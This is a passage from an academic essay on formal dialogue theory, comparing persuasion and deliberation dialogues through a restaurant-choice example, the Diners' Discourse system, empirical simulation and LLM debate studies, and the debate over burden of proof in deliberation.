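A system should declare at the start whether a dialogue is a persuasion or a deliberation, as Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton recommend for formal settings, because both may open with the same question. Diners' Discourse does this by creating each dialogue as one type or the other before anyone speaks.

The program should also store private and agreed rules separately. Diners' Discourse keeps each agent's preferences in that agent's own knowledge base, and keeps a separate record for the deliberation of the agreed rule and how it changes. A user who clicks on a move in the deliberation sees the agreed rule at that point, next to everyone's commitments. Without separate storage, the program could easily treat a preference that one diner has revealed as something the group has adopted.

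The two dialogues need different stopping tests. The persuasion in Diners' Discourse ends when every agent has committed to the proponent's initial choice being acceptable. The deliberation ends when all the agents agree on an option and the program can derive that it is acceptable from the agreed rule and their pooled commitments, excluding those about private preferences. Neither test covers failure. A practical system would need to recognise that the persuasion ought to fail if the opponents' criteria rule out the proponent's option. In the simplest systems that Prakken describes, a two-party persuasion also ends when the proponent retracts the main claim.

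Agents should also expect more openness in deliberation than in persuasion. Deliberators want everyone's knowledge to be as complete as possible, since a missing fact could lead the whole group to a bad choice. They can settle factual questions by inquiry, pooling what they know. A persuader may have a reason to withhold information. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton give the example of an opponent who doesn't know that the option they currently prefer meets one of their own criteria, where the persuader would do best to conceal that fact.

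How much a persuader gains by withholding information depends on the opponent's rule. Concealing La Zingara's merits from Jane achieves little, because she should concede once the Thai Palace meets her own criteria. George also compares prices, so if Harry knew of a cheaper place with good food, he would have a strong reason not to mention it.

The speech-act conditions don't prevent this, because an agent breaks a pre-condition by making a false claim but not by leaving out a fact. Allowing such omissions is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that the persuader has the other person's best interests at heart, and with Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as the situation requires. A designer who wants persuaders to disclose unfavourable facts would have to add a rule requiring it.

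The question matters in public consultation, which Kirchev and colleagues have in mind as a use for the protocols. A government could use persuasion to explain and defend a policy, and deliberation to find out which options have public support and to work towards a consensus. Kirchev and colleagues warn that using the protocols in practice would need careful ethical thought, particularly given the spread of disinformation. A sensible precaution would be to tell citizens which kind of dialogue they are in, because these rules entitle them to expect the facts that count against the policy only in a deliberation.

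### A simulation and a study of language models

In *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, Black and Bentley (2011) tested whether deliberating gets better results than a simpler procedure, which Diners' Discourse can't show. They used the system that Black and Atkinson had designed, in which two agents look for an action they both find acceptable. The agents take turns to give an argument for or against an action, agree to an action, or pass. The dialogue succeeds after two agreements in a row to the same action and fails after two passes in a row. Black and Bentley compared this system with a simple form of consensus, in which the agents exchange no arguments and just check whether any action is acceptable to both from the start.

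Black and Bentley ran 1.8 million randomly generated cases with different numbers of actions, values and arguments. Consensus-forming failed more than half the time, while up to 90 per cent of dialogues succeeded, depending on the settings. They also scored each outcome by whether the agents would still accept it if they knew all the arguments. Consensus-forming produced the better outcome in fewer than 3 per cent of cases. But with only two actions to choose from, the two methods most often did equally well, and the dialogue took more computing.

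This is good evidence that exchanging arguments helps, at least in random cases and compared with a weak alternative. But it doesn't test the 2013 account of deliberation, because each agent keeps its own ranking of values throughout and the pair never build an agreed rule.

A later experiment on the same system helps explain the gain. In *Arguing from similar positions*, Murphy, Black and Luck (2016) varied how many arguments the two agents shared at the start. They found that similar agents agreed less often, though they had expected the opposite. If both agents start with the same arguments, for example, neither can tell the other anything new, so talking can't make any further action acceptable to either of them. Dialogue helps in this system by giving agents new information, which would help a persuader's audience just as much.

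Researchers still use Prakken's six speech acts for persuasion. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues, including Atkinson, used them to build a platform for debates between people and large language models. People and models write freely, and a language model labels each sentence as a claim, a concession or one of the other acts. Diners' Discourse cannot label sentences this way. The platform then updates the commitments and declares a winner when someone concedes the opponent's initial claim or retracts their own.

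The 192 debates involved 13 students and nine versions of three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium). All were about government intervention in British healthcare, immigration and welfare. Crowdworkers who read excerpts ranked all nine versions above every student for persuasiveness. In the ranking by formal wins, a student came first and students took five of the top ten places. That ranking is hard to interpret because a model lost only if it judged that it had conceded or retracted. A model that held its position could therefore do well without arguing well, as Robinson and colleagues acknowledge. Newer systems have long since overtaken all three models.

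Robinson and colleagues implement only persuasion, so their study doesn't use the distinction between persuasion and deliberation. They do not cite the 2013 paper. Their debaters defend assigned left-wing or right-wing positions, and the platform has no private preference rule for a persuader to discover and satisfy. In the more elaborate versions of the models, a separate component picks the most persuasive sentences by qualities such as tone, clarity and emotional impact, whereas a persuader in the 2013 paper would try to find out what the opponent wants. The two projects share an author and Prakken's speech acts, but that is no evidence that the 2013 analysis influenced the later project.

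## Who has to prove what, and what happens when a dialogue changes type

When Harry tries to persuade the others to go to the Thai Palace, he has to show that it meets their criteria. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton argue that he has no such obligation in a deliberation: "There is, therefore, no burden of proof in a deliberation dialogue". This claim has drawn more criticism than any other in the paper.

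Their reason is that nobody begins a deliberation committed to an option. In the Prolog version of the example, the persuasion starts from a query about a named restaurant, `acceptableRestaurant(thaiPalace)`, and Harry has to get the others to agree that the answer is "yes". The deliberation starts from `acceptableRestaurant(X)`, where X could be any restaurant, so no one has an option to defend and the whole group looks for a restaurant to substitute for X.

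Whether deliberators have a burden of proof depends on what that burden is. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton describe the persuader's burden as a duty to satisfy the opponents' criteria. Deliberators don't have that duty, because they choose by an agreed rule. But in the usual sense, anyone whose claim is challenged has a burden of proof, and people who start without a favourite option still make claims.

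### Escaping a burden, or imposing one

The no-burden claim matters most in the paper's account of dialogue shifts, where a conversation changes from one type to another. Many shifts are harmless. If nobody knew whether Thai food was healthy, Harry could ask someone who did and then go back to persuading. A deliberation that can't reach a consensus may have to turn into persuasion or, more usually, negotiation. Shifts cause problems when people conceal them or fail to notice them. Walton and Krabbe explain the appeal to force as a shift of this kind. A threat can be legitimate in a negotiation but not in persuasion, so someone who answers an argument with a threat has changed the type of dialogue without saying so.

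A persuader who is losing has a motive to shift the dialogue to deliberation. Suppose the cab costs eleven dollars, so Harry should fail to persuade George, who compares prices. If Harry says "let's think about what would suit all of us" and George goes along with it, price will count only if somebody else seconds it. The group may decide to choose by food and wine, which makes the Thai Palace acceptable again, although Harry never answered George's objection. He has then escaped his burden of proof and gained an equal say in a decision that was up to the people he was trying to persuade.

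A deliberator can also gain by becoming an advocate. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton illustrate this with Jane's remark that Nosh lacks atmosphere. Suppose there is also a noodle bar next door with good, healthy food but no atmosphere.

1. The diners are deliberating, and Jane says that Nosh lacks atmosphere.
2. Before anyone endorses the criterion, Harry starts to argue for the Thai Palace. If the others let the dialogue become persuasion, Jane is now an opponent, and Harry can treat her remark as a statement of what she personally requires.
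3. George mentions the noodle bar. Harry replies that Jane can't accept it, because she insists on atmosphere.
4. Jane gives up the noodle bar, even though it meets both criteria in her private rule and the group never adopted atmosphere.

By doing this, Harry loses his say in the outcome, because a persuader leaves the decision to the people he is persuading. He can regain his say by steering the conversation back to deliberation, where Jane would keep the unwanted commitment and lose the right to decide by her own criteria. But she may retract the commitment, because her private rule doesn't include atmosphere, so the trick works only if she doesn't notice it.

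A deliberator may instead try to take the opponent's role by telling the others, in effect, to convince him. If they accept this, his private rule replaces the agreed one and the burden of proof falls on everybody else. But he would still be bound by any criterion he had already suggested, as Jane would be by atmosphere.

### How a tentative remark hardened

In their 2010 chapter, Walton and colleagues wrote that there "appears to be no burden of proof" in deliberation comparable to the one in persuasion, but that nobody had yet studied the matter. They added that strong enough objections may force a deliberator to abandon a proposal, which they counted as progress rather than defeat.

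In *Burden of Proof in Deliberation Dialogs*, Walton (2010) distinguishes a global burden, which the parties fix at the outset and which determines who has won at the end, from a local burden, which attaches to a particular argument during the dialogue. His working hypothesis is that burdens become relevant only when a deliberation shifts to persuasion. People first collect ideas that nobody has to defend, then argue for particular solutions as they would in a persuasion dialogue, and finally return to deliberation to decide. The shift is legitimate because the persuasion helps the group choose well.

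One of Walton's examples is a debate in Rhode Island over no-fault car insurance, in which both sides presumably wanted lower premiums. In the exchange he constructs, the critics ask for proof that the new system would lower premiums, the supporters ask for proof that it wouldn't, and the two sides then argue about who has to prove what. The same problem arises in persuasion, and Walton concludes that a proposal carries a local burden just as a claim does. Anyone who makes a proposal has to defend it and may have to retract it if they can't. To win, a proposal needs only more support than its rivals.

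Walton applies the same reasoning to public dangers. After contaminated heparin, an anticoagulant, killed patients, a member of a US congressional committee suggested that importers should have to prove their ingredients safe, instead of regulators having to prove them unsafe. Walton would not fix such a burden in advance. On his account, someone who alleges that a proposal would cause serious harm must produce at least a little evidence. The proposal's supporter must then show that it is safe, to a standard that depends on how serious and likely the harm is and on the benefits the proposal would bring.

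So Walton already thought that burdens arise in the middle of a deliberation when he and his co-authors wrote in 2013 that deliberation has none. The unqualified sentence is at best a careless summary of his earlier view. He later moved closer to the 2013 claim. In *Speech Acts and Burden of Proof in Computational Models of Deliberation Dialogue*, Walton, Toniolo and Norman (2016) argue that deliberators may leave a criticism unanswered without breaking a rule, whereas they model the burden in persuasion as an obligation to respond. In 2010, Walton would have let the other participants demand the retraction of an undefended proposal. In passages that Godden and Wells quote, the 2016 paper lets such a proposal remain under consideration, and the group may even adopt it if there is no alternative or if new information resolves the objection.

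One argument for this leniency is that circumstances can change while people are still deciding. Walton and Toniolo (2016), in *Deliberation, Practical Reasoning and Problem-solving*, imagine customers choosing between chocolate and vanilla gelato when the shop's owner brings out a tub of cherry. They argue that the issue in persuasion stays fixed throughout, but deliberators must be able to add and remove options as they learn more. Walton, Toniolo and Norman, in *Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue*, describe a man called Brian whose scanner prints a black line down every page. He finds a mark on a strip of plastic and can't clean it off until his wife suggests a soft cleaning pad. Had Brian permanently ruled out cleaning the plastic after his first attempt, he might have sent the scanner back to the manufacturer.

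But this only shows that people should be able to revive a proposal. As Godden and Wells point out, new information can also rescue a claim in a persuasion dialogue, where the speaker withdraws the claim and brings it back once there is an answer to the objection. Deliberators could do the same with proposals.

Walton softened his position again in a 2019 survey chapter, *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*. He still denies that deliberation has a global burden, but he allows a "burden of defending or justifying a proposal" once the group is discussing proposals. Even someone who offers an option merely for consideration may have to justify it. It's hard to extract one settled view from this, because he also holds that the attempt to justify the option turns the dialogue into persuasion, and Godden and Wells quote him as concluding in the same chapter that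 deliberation has no burden of proof.

### When deliberators can ask for reasons

The disagreement is partly about timing. In *The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2007), McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons divide a deliberation into eight stages, and most later work on the subject starts from their model. The participants open with a question about what to do, then share goals, constraints and facts. They propose options, consider them, revise them, recommend one, confirm that they accept it, and close the dialogue.

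As Godden and Wells explain this model's rules, participants can demand a justification only at the inform and consider stages, and the speaker must then retract or try to persuade the questioner. The arguing is over by the recommend stage, where someone moves that the group adopt an option, everybody votes, and the first option to win unanimous support is confirmed. The group can therefore end up with an option that everyone accepts but nobody likes best, if it comes up first. People can thus be required to give reasons for proposing an option but not for recommending one, which is roughly the reverse of Walton's usual view.

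| | Burden of someone who suggests an option | Burden of someone who says the group should take it |
|---|---|---|
| McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons | To justify it or retract it, if asked | None: the group simply votes |
| Walton, for the most part | None | To show that it is better supported than its rivals |
| Godden and Wells | To show that it is possible | To show that the group ought to take it |

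### What a proposer owes

Godden and Wells accept that a deliberation starts with no burden of proof, since nobody has taken a position yet. But they deny that people can then make proposals without committing themselves to anything. If proposing were free of commitment, they argue, nobody could properly respond to a proposal by asking for reasons. Doubting a claim is a move of this kind in the standard model of a critical discussion, where the doubter doesn't have to justify the doubt. Proposals are different, because people routinely challenge them and expect an answer.

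According to Godden and Wells, a proposer must be able to show, if asked, that the option is possible in four senses:

- **Worldly:** nothing about the physical world or the available technology rules it out.
- **Deontic:** the group is permitted to do it.
- **Instrumental:** it would achieve the group's goal or solve its problem.
- **Practical:** the group has the time and resources to do it.

They write a burden of proof as a triple of the person who bears it, what that person has put forward, and the standard it has to meet. For an option Φ, the burdens of a proposer P and a recommender R are

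⟨P, Φᵢ, ◇Φ⟩ and ⟨R, Φ!, □Φ⟩,

where Φᵢ means "we could do Φ", Φ! means "let's do Φ", ◇ means "it is possible that" and □ means "it ought to be that". The recommender has the proposer's burden as well, because it makes no sense to say that we ought to do something but can't. The proposer does not have the recommender's. "There is a better option" refutes a recommendation, but it leaves a proposal standing. How much proof is enough is up to the deliberators.

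Godden and Wells rewrite the restaurant example to show that people already hold one another to such standards. Their version is set at a conference in East Lansing, Michigan. David suggests the Faculty Club. Peter objects that only members can eat there and that the club won't admit the students in their group. Then Matt says that he is a member and can sign the students in as guests. The club is now a real option, but Godden and Wells still fault David because he had no answer to an objection he should have expected.

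Jean is more careful. She says they could go to Tannen, an upscale Italian restaurant, "if it weren't so far away". Peter turns out to have a minivan, but Jean would have done nothing wrong even if he hadn't, because she acknowledged the obstacle when she made the suggestion.

The comparison separates criticism of an option from criticism of the person who proposed it. Matt's membership makes the Faculty Club a workable option, but David's suggestion still wasn't a responsible one. This seems hard on David, since his suggestion prompted Matt to mention his membership. When each person knows only some of the facts, a group needs suggestions that the speaker can't defend alone. Still, David could have got the same help by asking whether anyone was a member. Godden and Wells also allow even fantastical ideas if the speaker admits the difficulty.

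Once Peter objects, someone has to show that the group can eat at the club, and the obvious person is the one who suggested it. A defender of Walton could say that the objection shifts the dialogue to persuasion, so deliberation itself remains free of burdens. Godden and Wells rightly call this "merely semantic", since someone still has to meet the burden after the shift.

### Does the distinction survive?

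Godden and Wells also object more broadly that the contrast between adversarial persuasion and cooperative deliberation is in a sense "more a product of their description than their actual features". A theorist could just as well describe persuasion as a joint effort to find out whether a claim is acceptable, in which even the person who gives up a mistaken view benefits. The only difference they see that bears on burden of proof is that somebody enters a persuasion dialogue with a position already taken.

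Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton are open to this criticism. They contrast conflict with cooperation, yet they expect their persuader to have the other diners' best interests at heart. If Harry drops the Thai Palace as soon as it fails George's criteria, he is hardly an adversary.

However, whose criteria settle the choice depends little on how friendly people are. In a persuasion dialogue, Jane can refuse any restaurant that fails her private rule, however kindly Harry recommends it, but in a deliberation she may have to accept one. Godden and Wells don't address this contrast between private and agreed rules, so the paper's central distinction still holds. Saying that the parties jointly test whether a proposal is acceptable leaves open whom it must be acceptable to, which is the main thing to settle when choosing an action.

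The claim that deliberation carries no burden of proof does not hold, at least as worded. Even a diner with a train to catch has to defend the claim that quick service is essential. The core rules also let deliberators ask "why". If Harry says that Thai food is healthy, Jane can ask for his reason, though the protocol determines whether he has to give one.

What the rules don't cover is the bare suggestion. When Harry says "there is the Thai Palace", nothing enters his commitment store about whether the group could actually go there, so the others have nothing to ask "why" about. A designer could fix this by treating a proposal as a commitment to the statement that the option is possible. Harry would then have to support that statement or retract it, and nobody's preference rule would change. (Godden and Wells planned to build a working model of their own that includes the burden of proposing.)

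The instrumental requirement is harder to fit in. Early in a deliberation, the group hasn't agreed on what it wants from a restaurant, so Harry can show little more than that the Thai Palace serves dinner. Godden and Wells sometimes expect more of a proposer. In another of their cases, Frank suggests a restaurant called Meat, and they think Chris, a vegan, is right to criticize him, although Frank can answer that a vegan food truck will be parked outside. If proposers had to answer for every preference they knew of, private criteria would constrain the group before it had adopted any. It would be better to ask Frank to show only that the group can eat at Meat, and to let Chris argue that vegan food should be an essential criterion.

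The account of shifts needs only a small correction. If Harry slips from persuasion into deliberation, he must still be able to show that there is a way to reach the Thai Palace. He no longer has to show that it meets George's condition on price, which is the burden he wanted to escape.

### How later authors have used the paper

Walton died before he could answer Godden and Wells. Godden and Wells cite the 2013 paper as a statement of the view they reject and as a source for the restaurant case, which they describe as a recurring example in the literature. Kirchev and colleagues drew on the distinction when they built private and agreed rules into Diners' Discourse.

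In his survey chapter, Walton draws on the paper to give advice on telling the two dialogues apart. He repeats four of the eight Debatepedia topics and the argument that the debaters have no power to act, and concludes that an argument about what to do may still be persuasion. He also returns to the academics looking for dinner, this time to show how a disagreement over whether a restaurant is too far away can turn a deliberation into persuasion about the facts. But his advice leaves out the private and agreed rules.

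That omission affects how he classifies his main example of deliberation, a medical consultation. The example comes from Lamiani and colleagues (2017), who studied 30 consultations about haemophilia and found at least one deliberation in 80 per cent of them. A doctor urges a patient with hepatitis to start a treatment. The patient refuses because he feels well and has never taken medicine, even for flu. The doctor replies that the virus can cause no symptoms for 30 years, puts the chance of success at 80 per cent and promises that they can stop if the side effects are too severe. The patient then agrees. By the 2013 criteria this looks like persuasion, or at least a long stretch of persuasion within a deliberation, because the doctor argues for one option almost from the start and the patient decides by his own standards whether the answers are good enough.
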